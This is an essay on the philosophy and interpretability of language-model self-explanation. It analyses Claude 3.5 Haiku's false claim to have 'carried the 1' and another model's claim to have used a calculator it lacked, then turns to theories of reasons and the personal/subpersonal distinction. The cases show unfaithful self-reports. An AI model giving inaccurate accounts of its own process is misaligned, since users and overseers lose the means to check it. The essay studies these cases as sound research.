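# Which Internal Computations Count as a Language Model's Reasons When It Explains Itself

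## The question, and a model that explains how it adds

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When asked why it gave an answer, it writes an explanation that is usually fluent and often convincing. A self-explanation is a model's account, given during or after answering, of why it answered as it did. People use self-explanations to find mistakes, to judge whether a stated reason was the real one, and to decide how far to trust an answer. All of these uses assume that the explanation is related in some way to what happened inside the model. What that relation should be is partly a philosophical question, because a great deal happens inside a model, and people who ask someone for reasons rarely want to hear about everything that happened in that person's head.

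In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, the model described the method taught in schools. It said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make the 9 in the tens place. The researchers had also traced much of the computation behind the 95, and they found that the model had used a different method.

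### How the model reaches 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. At each token's position it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. Some layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from the tokens so far to the next token.

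Single neurons in such a network are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained an easier-to-interpret stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million units spread across the layers. These units are called features. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers match to a describable content, such as "this number ends in 9", by looking at the texts on which it is active. For a single prompt, they can then graph which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap those features in the model itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Such a deliberate change to an internal state is called an intervention.

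For 36 + 59 the graph contains two main pathways, and they run in parallel.

One pathway estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57, a rough reading of the 59, feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature feeds one for a sum near 92.

The other pathway determines the last digit. A feature for a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That feature feeds one that is active when one of the numbers ends in 6 and the other in 9, which in turn feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. The researchers call the 6-and-9 feature a "lookup table" feature, because the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

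The pathways then combine. The sum is near 92 and it ends in 5, so it is 95.

This works without a carry if the estimate is off by less than 5, because at most one whole number that close to the estimate can have any given last digit. Around 92, those numbers run from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. The school method needs the carry because the tens digits, 3 and 5, make 8, which has to become 9. The estimate here isn't a sum of tens digits, so it doesn't need that correction.

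To test whether the model uses the 6-and-9 feature or the feature is merely present, Lindsey and colleagues turned to a text that does not look like a sum. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and finding the last digit of that year means adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which fits because 9 + 9 ends in 8. They also drew the graph for the conversation in which the model explained itself, working back from the 95, and found the same set of features as for the bare sum. So the model was explaining an answer it had reached through the same pathways.

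### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The model's reply is a plausible explanation of how to add 36 and 59 to get 95, because its steps are valid and in the right order. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model produced the answer. An explanation can be very plausible but barely faithful, or the reverse.

Whether an explanation's words can help produce an answer depends on when the model writes them. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input, so its words can contribute to the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this in an experiment. It gave models four-digit additions written out column by column, from right to left, with each line stating the incoming carry, the digit to write down and the outgoing carry. The incoming carry could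 then be changed while the rest of the arithmetic stayed fixed. In such a text, the carry is part of the input the model can use for the next column. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, wrote "carried the 1" after it had already written 95, so those words cannot have helped to produce that answer.

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful even when it comes before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared two examples. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text described. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, which suggests that the model guessed, though the researchers allow that their method might have missed a calculation. A reader could not tell from the style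 of the two texts which one was faithful.

There is less reason to trust an explanation given after the fact. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed for claims about self-explanation, distinguishes two computations. The first produces the answer. The second is a further forward pass that takes the answer as given and isn't guaranteed to use the internal state that drove the first, so it could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

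Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a good account of why that might have happened with the sum. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" directly, with no such hints. It learned the two skills separately, and no part of training required its explanations to match its calculations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it does so.

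This result does not justify a claim about all self-reports. Attention layers let later positions draw on activations at earlier ones, so the second computation can use information from the first. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes later experiments in which researchers planted a known concept in a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. With the best protocol, Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20 per cent of the time. That rate is too low to make such reports dependable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models invent everything they write about themselves.

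### Two readings, and an argument for the second

What would Claude 3.5 Haiku have had to say for its explanation to be accurate?

On the unrestricted reading, a self-explanation is accurate only if it matches the whole process that produced the answer. On the restricted reading, it describes only the internal states that play the role of attitudes, and it is accurate if it gets those right. An attitude is a state, such as a belief, goal or intention, whose content can be stated as a proposition. An example is the belief that the shop is closed.

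Taken literally, the unrestricted reading sets a standard that no explanation of ordinary length could meet. Lindsey and colleagues note that graphs for addition prompts contain many features that merely represent that the prompt involves numbers, and many others that merely make a number a likelier output. The model needs these features, but no one who asks how it got 95 wants to hear about them. Anthropic also says that the method used to produce these graphs captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

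A more lenient version of the unrestricted reading would let an explanation summarise, as long as it covered the main causes and contradicted none of them. This version is worth taking seriously because the model could have met it in one sentence: "I estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately." That sentence is shorter than what the model wrote, so lack of space doesn't explain whatever is wrong with its reply.

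The case for the restricted reading begins from what people want when they ask for an explanation. It runs as follows.

1. Someone who asks a speaker why they gave an answer is asking for the speaker's motivating reasons.
2. A motivating reason is the content of an attitude on which the speaker acted.
3. Only some of the computations behind an answer play the role of an attitude.
4. So an explanation that is silent about the other computations makes no error by its silence.

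A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acted, whether or not it was a good one. Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work and tells a colleague he did so because rain was forecast. That was his reason even if he misread the forecast and the rain was due the next day. His answer leaves out how his visual system turned marks on a screen into words. He would not have taken the umbrella without that processing, but no one would call his answer inaccurate for omitting it. On the restricted reading, a language model's explanation can likewise be accurate while omitting computations that its answer depended on but that were not its reasons.

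Choi (2026) defends a similar view in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. Choi argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense", and that language models can supply these. Critics who complain that models cannot explain themselves are, in Choi's view, confusing explaining with reporting the chain of activations behind an output. Choi adds that people don't report their neural activity when they explain a remark either.

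This is close to the restricted reading but requires less. For Choi, a justification is correct when it is consistent with the structure of the domain. In arithmetic, any valid derivation of 95 would seem to meet that test, whatever the model did to get there, so someone who had never come across the model could write one. The restricted reading requires the content of the explanation to be the content of an attitude on which the model acted. Without that requirement, a self-explanation does not have much to do with the model that gives it.

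The four steps are not equally secure. The first is true of many why-questions, but surely not all. Someone whom a model has advised against a medical test may want to know about anything that swayed the advice, including influences that no one would call the model's reasons. A defender can answer that this is a different question and calls for a different reply. That seems right, but it makes the accuracy of an explanation depend on what the listener wanted to know, which the words alone often do not settle. This will matter most in experiments where researchers plant an influence on the answer and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

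The second step assumes that a model has attitudes to act on. If it has none, every omission from its explanations would be excused, but every sentence of the form "I said this because I believed that" would be false, because there would be no belief to describe. The third step says only that some computations play the role of an attitude and others do not. Applying it to a particular feature requires a test for being an attitude. Without one, a defender could excuse any awkward omission by claiming that what the model left out was not an attitude.

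Finally, the conclusion applies only to what a speaker leaves out, so the four steps don't excuse a speaker who names an attitude that played no part.

### What the argument does for "carried the 1"

Set the model's reply beside the pathways, clause by clause.

The first step in the model's reply is to add the ones, 6 + 9 = 15. This nearly matches the computation, because one feature responds to a final 6 and a final 9. By the researchers' labels, however, that feature passes on that the sum ends in 5, and its pathway does not include the 1 that would be carried. The next step in the reply is to carry the 1, but the researchers found no evidence of a carry. The last step is to add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The pathway that determines the size of the sum uses approximate values of both full numbers instead of adding the tens digits as a column.

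The reply also omits the estimate and the fact that two pathways ran side by side. Under the restricted reading, these omissions are not mistakes if those computations do not play the role of attitudes, which is at least a reasonable guess. But this does not excuse "I carried the 1", which names a step rather than leaving one out.

We can be fairly sure, but not certain, that the step did not occur. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The stand-in leaves gaps, which the researchers mark in the graph but cannot interpret, and the method takes the workings of attention as given. The method could miss a carry in either place.

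The finding also does not extend to language models in general. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports interventions on the circuits that handle individual digits in three-digit sums. In one test, its authors replaced the activity for the units digit with activity from another sum, chosen so that the units would now produce a carry. They then checked whether the output kept the old tens digit (572) or raised it by one (582). They concluded from such tests that the digit circuits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. Some models may well carry, so the finding is limited to this sum in this model, where researchers found a route to 95 that needs no carry and saw no sign of a carry beside it.

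Granting that much, there are three things one might say about the reply.

The plainest verdict is that the reply is a false report of a process. It is in the first person and the past tense, lists steps in order, and answers the question "how did you get that?". The four-step argument is about why-questions, but this question asks for the steps someone took, so it is harder to read as a request for motivating reasons. On this verdict, the two readings agree that the reply is wrong but differ over whether leaving out the estimate is a second fault. The model's general knowledge does not make the reply correct on the restricted reading. The model can recite the school method, so perhaps it believes that you carry when the ones digits add up to more than nine, but a motivating reason has to be something the speaker acted on, and the model did not act on that belief to get the answer.

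A gentler verdict is that the reply is a justification presented as a report. The derivation is sound and a reader can use it to check the answer, which is roughly what Choi thinks explanations are for. The fault would then be writing "I carried" where "one carries" would have been true. This hardly matters to a pupil checking homework, but it does matter to someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A person who uses the school method tends to go wrong by forgetting a carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit should go wrong when the estimate is too far out, and its answer should then have the right last digit but be off by ten or more. The justification is good evidence that 95 is correct, but it is no evidence of where the model will go wrong.

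Or one might say that the model answered a different question, namely how to add 36 and 59. This fits the account of how it learned to explain, because much of what people write about sums is meant to teach a method. It also fits ordinary usage, since a teacher who asks a child "how did you get that?" often wants to see whether the child knows the procedure. On this view, the reply doesn't describe what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it doesn't misdescribe it. It is also not a self-explanation, so neither reading applies to it. The user cannot tell from the text that the model answered a different question.

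These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what the sentence means and the last is mainly about where it came from. A listener has only the sentence to go on, and it means that a carry took place. The false-report verdict is therefore the best of the three, though we can be only as confident in it as the tracing evidence allows.

People may misdescribe their own arithmetic in the same way. Jack Lindsey, the paper's lead author, said of this result in Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* that "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either". Someone who sees at once that 36 and 59 make 95, but recites the school method when a friend asks how, may be making the same mistake as the model. The model's reply is false even if people make this mistake too. But people who misdescribe their mental arithmetic still have reasons for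 plenty of what they say, so one false report about a sum cannot show that a model has no reasons.

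## Whether a machine's output has reasons or only causes

The first two steps of the argument for the restricted reading concern motivating reasons. They come from the philosophy of action, where philosophers developed them with people in mind. When a loan-scoring program rejects an applicant, the rejection certainly has an explanation, but it is much less clear that the program had a reason.

### Three kinds of reason

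Suppose the man who carried an umbrella to work misread the forecast because he had left his glasses at home.

Suppose a man who has left his glasses at home misreads the forecast, thinks it is for rain, and takes an umbrella. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and he has none for taking the umbrella, since no rain is coming. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. His is that the forecast is for rain, which is false. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains what someone does. His belief about the forecast and his having left his glasses at home both explain why he takes the umbrella, but he doesn't take it in light of that fact about his glasses.

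The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her infidelity motivates him although it never happened, his belief in it explains why he kills her, and nothing favours killing her.

An explanatory reason is whatever explains why something happens, as rust explains why a gate sticks. Nobody disputes that a neural network's outputs have reasons of this sort, but there is disagreement about whether they also have motivating reasons.

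Donald Davidson's influential 1963 account of acting for a reason identified a person's reason with a pair of mental states. Few philosophers now agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly because people deciding what to do think about the world and seldom about their own minds. The man, for example, was thinking about rain, not about his belief in rain. In the four-step argument, as in the majority view, the reason is the content of the attitude. The choice matters little for language models because, on most accounts, acting on a consideration requires believing or knowing it. A system with no states that work as beliefs therefore has no motivating reasons, whether reasons are states or contents.

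The choice does clarify what counts as a false self-explanation. If a man says he took his umbrella "because the forecast was for rain" when it wasn't, he is wrong about the forecast but right about why he took the umbrella.

### Davidson's "because"

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the question, credits him with overturning that consensus.

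Suppose the man had a second reason to take the umbrella. He had borrowed it from a colleague and promised to return it. He knew about both the forecast and the promise, and either would make sense of what he did. But he may have taken the umbrella only because of the promise. Davidson's argument relies on cases like this. Speaks (2004) reconstructs the argument in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*.

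1. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that this action is of that kind.
2. A person can have such an attitude and belief, and perform the action, and yet not perform it for that reason.
3. So it is not enough that the attitude and belief make the action reasonable. The person must have acted because of them.
4. The only good account of this "because" is a causal one.
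5. So the reason for which someone acts is among the causes of the action.

Davidson's argument depends mainly on the claim that no other account of "because" will do. Speaks observes that Davidson's main support for this claim is the lack of a real alternative, which makes the argument more a challenge to his opponents than a proof.

A language model can also give a sensible reason for its advice without having acted on that reason. Suppose a user writes that a scan is expensive and that he had the same scan a month ago. The model advises him not to have it and gives the recent scan as its reason. Both facts support the advice, so the explanation is sensible, but that doesn't show whether the model acted on the recent scan. Choi's standard requires only that a justification fit the domain, so it would accept the explanation whether or not the model did.

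*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which proposes tests for whether a model is really deceiving, applies Davidson's distinction to language models. It requires causal evidence that the objective researchers attribute to a model organises the model's behaviour. It also requires that the objective be the model's own, and reports that none of the experimental designs it tested could establish this. This second requirement looks too strong for self-explanation. An employee who files a report because the manager asked for it has acted for a reason and can state it correctly, even though the objective came from the manager.

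### The climber

Davidson also saw that causation is not enough. In a later paper he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His want and belief have caused what they would have justified, but he didn't drop the man for that reason, and he never chose to drop him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

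A bare causal test checks whether the action would have happened without the attitudes. The climber passes, since without that want and belief he would have held on. According to Brewer, the problem is that although the attitudes gave him a reason to let go, that fact played no part in causing him to do so. An equally frightening thought that gave him no such reason would also have loosened his grip. So a test for acting on a reason has to check whether the action depended on what the attitude favoured, not just on the attitude's presence.

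Davidson required that the attitudes cause the action "in the right way", but spelling that out has proved difficult. Speaks mentions one approach, which requires that attitudes keep guiding a simple movement while it happens, and that a more complicated action come about according to the agent's plan.

Suppose, similarly, that someone asks a language model to calculate a dose, and the model has states that function as the aim of keeping this user from harm and the belief that a wrong figure would do so. These states happen to disturb the arithmetic, and the model gives a wrong figure. If researchers suppressed the states, the model would give the right figure. Even so, the model didn't give the wrong figure in order to protect anyone. The feature swap in the addition study is better evidence than suppression would have been, because the year the model predicted after the swap fitted the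 new feature's content.

### Reasons without causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) belongs to the tradition that Davidson was arguing against. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. Suppose a driver raises an arm. Asked why, the driver says "to signal", and asked why signal, the driver says "to turn left". Each answer gives a wider description of what the driver is doing and shows why it seemed worth doing to the driver, but neither is a hypothesis about what set the arm in motion.

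This approach has an advantage in accounting for self-explanation. People can usually say at once why they did something, without looking for evidence. That would be puzzling if their answers were claims about causes, because we mostly need evidence to find out what caused what. Davidson noticed this difficulty and replied that nothing shows we can't know our reasons without evidence even if they are causes. In Speaks's view, this reply doesn't help us understand how such self-knowledge is possible.

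Non-causal accounts also address the case of the man with two reasons. Carl Ginet argues that the intention accompanying an action determines which reason the person acted for, whether or not that intention caused the action. If the man picked up the umbrella intending to keep his promise by doing so, the promise was his reason. Still, an archived 2009 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant.

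If the non-causal view is right, one should check a model's stated reason by seeing whether it fits the rest of what the model says and does, not by tracing its activations. That would take much less work. But the approach relies on an authority that people have about their own actions and that language models haven't been shown to have. Claude 3.5 Haiku said, without gathering any evidence, that it had carried the 1, and it was very probably wrong. This doesn't refute Anscombe, because the question was about the model's method, not its reasons. It does make the causal account more attractive for machines, because on that account there is a definite fact that the answer can get wrong.

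### Should we want reasons from machines?

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explanations of AI should be modeled on human explanatory reasons or on motivating reasons. Most writing on this question concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining the outputs of such systems when their workings are too complex to follow.

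In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) proposes that we explain machine learning systems as we explain one another. He takes the idea from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to it. From the design stance, we rely on what its parts are for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite case was a chess computer, whose next move is hard to predict from its circuits but much easier to predict if we treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules.

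Zerilli is concerned with people who need to know whether a decision about them was justified. When a judge explains a lenient sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful, people don't ask what the judge's neurons were doing. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a machine's decision is often adequate if it has a belief-desire structure, or something close to one, and tracks the system's behaviour. It need not be complete, and in some cases it need not be faithful to how the system computes.

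The tracking requirement rules out many empty explanations, but it doesn't close Davidson's gap. Two explanations can predict the same refusals in every case tried so far and still cite different considerations. A follower of Dennett may reply that if no behaviour in any situation would separate the two explanations, there is no real difference between them. That reply is harder to defend for a neural network than for a stranger, because researchers can inspect the network's internal computations for a difference.

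*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) bases its case for explainable AI on responsibility. In its example, a manager named Herbert has to fill a post, and a system ranks April, a Black woman, last. If the system makes the decision alone, and her race or gender drove the ranking, there may be nobody April can rightly blame. So a person should decide. But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know, so Herbert has to be able to understand the recommendation. Baum and colleagues think the system's reasons are an especially suitable explanation when he disagrees with it. Herbert could then weigh those reasons against his own. This is a good argument for wanting systems that have reasons and can state them, but it doesn't show that any system has them.

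*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) proposes giving up on motivating reasons and asking only whether a decision is justifiable, much as an appeal court asks whether the trial judge's stated grounds are sound without investigating the judge's true motives. One method the paper criticizes is LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model around it. Steve, whom a bank's system has refused a loan, might learn that a higher income would have changed the result. Stacey, another applicant, would get a different linear model, because each one approximates the system only near a single case. The paper argues that such methods are supposed to reveal the system's motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. Its proposal may well be the right policy for loans, or for the organ waiting lists it also discusses. But it can't replace faithful self-explanation,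 because people consult a model's stated reasons partly to find out whether grounds that look sound were the real ones.

### Graff's argument

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects the proposals of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues. Graff groups the main accounts of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits explainable AI.

On causal and dispositional accounts, the argument runs like this.

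1. Motivating reasons involve normative attitudes. The agent takes something to count in favour of what it does.
2. For an agent to have such attitudes, its causal or dispositional states must ground them.
3. It is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could do so.
4. So these accounts don't entitle anyone to speak of the model's reasons.

An example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows why having a disposition isn't enough for acting for a reason. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition explains his behaviour, but he doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. A classifier that refuses people with low incomes seems similar.

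On interpretative accounts, which stand closer to Anscombe, the argument is different.

1. A reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
2. So whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and answer them accurately. "Why should a low income count against someone?" would be one.
3. The explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.
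4. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.
5. So they provide no reason explanations on these accounts either.

Graff concludes that causal explanation is the better model for explainable AI, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of these systems and rely on them too heavily.

I think most readers will find this argument persuasive against classifiers. LIME attaches a number to Steve's income without explaining why income should matter. A language model is different because it can both make a decision and explain it. If a user asks why a recent scan counts against having another, the model can reply that a repeat scan seldom adds anything new. It may well change its advice if the user then says that the first scan was blurred.

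The claim about normative why-questions therefore weakens most, but only partly. A language model can answer such questions, but Graff also requires the answers to be accurate, and the accuracy of a model's answers about itself is in doubt. It would be circular to infer from a model's explanations that it has reasons and then to call the explanations accurate because they report those reasons. Showing that the model has those reasons requires evidence other than its own explanations.

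Follow-up questions can provide a little evidence that a model has reasons for what it says. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker who turns out to hold incompatible commitments loses the right to them and has to repair or withdraw what they said. Muhammad applied this standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer is very little evidence, but the method is sensible, and nobody could use it on a loan classifier, which can't answer follow-up questions. If a model kept its commitments through many such exchanges, we would also have some ground for crediting it with recognisable concerns and beliefs.

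Graff claims that it is *unclear* how a model's states could ground normative attitudes, and causal evidence can make that clearer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning for a different action. The agent then gave that other action a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the original one. Adding a single neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the content of the reasoning, and not just the presence of new text, evidently affected what the agent did.

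*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons. It uses a weak standard, which an agent meets if there is at least one alternative situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. Whether a model meets this standard depends largely on what it takes to "recognise" a reason, which brings back the question of Graff's normative attitudes. A dispositional account could say that to take a consideration as favouring an action is to be disposed to act on it, to cite it when asked, and to drop it on learning that it is false or irrelevant. A classifier has at most the first of these dispositions, but a language model could have all three, and researchers can test whether it does. Graff's argument doesn't settle whether having them would suffice for a normative attitude, because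 it was about systems that offer nothing comparable to test.

### Reasons for a neuron

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, come at the question from inside the network and give "reason" a mathematical definition.

They begin with a list of situations in which the network might find itself, such as a set of images it might have to classify. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. For any neuron, they record its activation in each situation, and this list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. They then treat the vector as evidence. Multiply the probability of each situation by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" a proposition is

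½ × ln (odds of the proposition afterwards ÷ odds before).

A made-up case with four equally likely images shows how this works.

| Image | Activation | e to that power |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 in thick strokes | 2 | 7.39 |
| A 3 in thin strokes | 1 | 2.72 |
| A 7 in thick strokes | 0 | 1.00 |
| A 7 in thin strokes | −1 | 0.37 |

The odds that the image shows a 3 start at 1 to 1. After the update they are 10.11 to 1.37, or about 7.39 to 1. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron supports "this is a 3" with strength 1. The same calculation for "the strokes are thick" gives odds of about 2.72 to 1 and a strength of 0.5. One neuron can therefore support several propositions at once, which suits networks whose neurons take part in many tasks. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding the neurons' vectors.

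They tried this on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 1,024 labelled images as the situations. They also checked that the strengths were related to the network's behaviour. In one layer, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a given digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit. Making the network identify an image as a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

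Hornischer and Leitgeb consider only epistemic reasons, which are reasons for believing something. These could still be motivating reasons, because people believe things for reasons too, and an answer such as 95 is closer to a belief than to an action such as taking an umbrella.

The problem with the definition is that it considers only how a neuron's activation varies across situations. Cutting all the neuron's outgoing connections would leave its vector, and every strength computed from it, unchanged, even though the neuron could no longer affect any output. The neuron would then be like the man who knows the forecast but takes the umbrella only because of his promise. The interventions on LeNet supply causal evidence, but they are a separate test, not part of what makes something a reason. The definition also does not require that anything be taken to count in favour of anything else.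 The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies from day to day, so it too has a reasons vector, and it would count as a strong reason for the proposition that it is summer.

Hornischer and Leitgeb define something closer to a normative reason for belief than to a motivating reason. Their definition measures how strongly a neuron's activity would support a proposition for someone who could read that activity. This is useful for finding out what information a network holds and where, and they offer it only as a first step towards describing a network's attitudes. But a motivating reason belongs to whoever acts on it, and the model answers the question, not the neuron.

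## The personal and the subpersonal level

Philosophers distinguish between personal-level and subpersonal explanations. A personal-level explanation accounts for the behavior of a whole agent, such as a model that answers a question, by what the agent believes, wants and can do. A subpersonal explanation accounts for how the agent's parts, such as neurons, make its abilities possible. "He took the umbrella because he thought the forecast was for rain" is a personal-level explanation. An account of how his visual system turned marks on a screen into words is subpersonal.

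The restricted reading seems to need the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels to separate reasons from everything a self-explanation may leave out, but it is doubtful that the distinction can do this.

### Pain, and two ways to read Dennett

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as one of his examples. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away because it hurts. We can give a good account of her quick movement by studying the nerves that carry signals from her fingers and the nerves that move her arm, but that account no longer mentions pain. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, quotes Dennett's remark that in moving from pain to nerves "we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

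Some philosophers think all personal-level explanation is like this. On their autonomist reading, explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires shows that the actions made sense, and such an explanation is judged by standards of rationality that have no place in a description of mechanisms. Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell, the usual examples, connect Dennett's distinction with Wilfrid Sellars's older contrast between a "space of reasons" and a "space of causes".

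The other reading is that subpersonal states realise personal-level ones. A person has a belief because some part of them is in a suitable state, and scientists can study that state. Dennett seems to have thought this about reasons. He says that a person's real reason for acting is the one whose content belongs to an event in the information processing that caused the action. The man with the umbrella knew about both the forecast and his promise to return it. On Dennett's account, the promise was his real reason if an event with the content "I promised to return this" helped to cause him to pick it up.

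On the autonomist reading, nobody could show from a model's activations that it had misstated its reasons, because activations and reasons belong to different kinds of explanation. Researchers who suppress a feature to test a stated reason therefore assume the second reading. So does anyone who adopts the restricted reading, since they look for internal states that play the role of attitudes.

### Kinds of explanation or kinds of state

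Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that Dennett's distinction separates kinds of explanation and that people misuse it to separate kinds of state.

Drayson uses the example of a broken window. We can explain why it broke by citing the stone that someone threw. She calls this explanation horizontal because it runs from an earlier event to a later one. We can also explain why glass shatters the way it does by citing its molecular structure. This explanation is vertical because it runs from a thing to its parts. Everyday psychology is horizontal because it explains an action by citing the beliefs and desires that led up to it. Subpersonal psychology is vertical. It breaks an ability into simpler abilities that belong to parts of the person, then breaks those down until the parts are so simple that they need no psychological description.

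Drayson's later entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a 1974 model of working memory, which helps explain how people do mental arithmetic. One component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the other two.

The two kinds of explanation may be about the same thing. Jerry Fodor held that having a belief is standing in a computational relation to an internal representation. If he was right, the belief cited in a personal explanation is the same thing as the computational state cited in a subpersonal one. Drayson points out that someone who holds this view can't also sort states into personal and subpersonal ones, although Fodor and others have continued to do so.

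This spoils the hope of using the distinction as a filter on a model's computations.

1. Any computation that contributes to a model's abilities can figure in a subpersonal explanation.
2. If some internal states realise the model's attitudes, those states contribute to its abilities too.
3. So the fact that a computation figures in a subpersonal explanation doesn't show that it isn't one of the model's reasons.

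Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for a sum near 92. The feature helps explain how the model can add, so the explanation is subpersonal. The model may still have believed that the sum was near 92, but we need some other test to find out whether it did.

Tracing a model's computation also fits awkwardly into Drayson's scheme. The graph for 36 + 59 is a horizontal explanation because it explains a single answer by the events that led to it, but everything it cites is a part of the model. So an explanation can have the form of "he took it because he believed it would rain" without citing anything that anyone has shown to be a belief.

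Drayson thinks people who call a state "subpersonal" usually have a different distinction in mind, the one Stephen Stich drew in 1978 between beliefs and subdoxastic states. A subdoxastic state carries information and affects behaviour, but a person can't access it or use it in inference as they can a belief. Stich's distinction sorts states, so the restricted reading needs it or something like it, as well as a test that researchers can apply to a network.

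Drayson holds that Dennett wanted to make it respectable to apply psychological terms to parts of people, and that the autonomists are really discussing Sellars's contrast. The conference abstract disputes her account of Dennett on the grounds that he held different views on different topics. On this reading, he was an autonomist about pain but thought information processing realised our reasons. For awareness, he proposed replacing the everyday word with two technical terms that apply to whole persons but have subpersonal criteria.

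This reading of Dennett is persuasive, but it doesn't give us a way to pick out which computations count as reasons. If personal-level explanations are autonomous, no computation is a reason. If computations realise reasons, we still have to determine which ones do. And if we may revise our everyday terms, as Dennett did with "aware", we have to choose the criteria ourselves.

### Is there a personal level at all?

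Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, argues that there appears to be no personal level. Philosophers have proposed many marks of such a level, including consciousness, rational coherence and responsibility. Some philosophers rely on little more than emphasis, as in "my visual cortex doesn't see the tree, *I* see the tree." Rupert answers that a whole often has properties that its parts lack, without this creating a new level of reality. A body has a height, for example, while its arm has only a length. Making a person the grammatical subject doesn't establish a personal level either. We can say that cells in Joe's visual system are firing, or that Joe is in the state of having firing cells, but the second sentence doesn't turn the firing into something Joe does.

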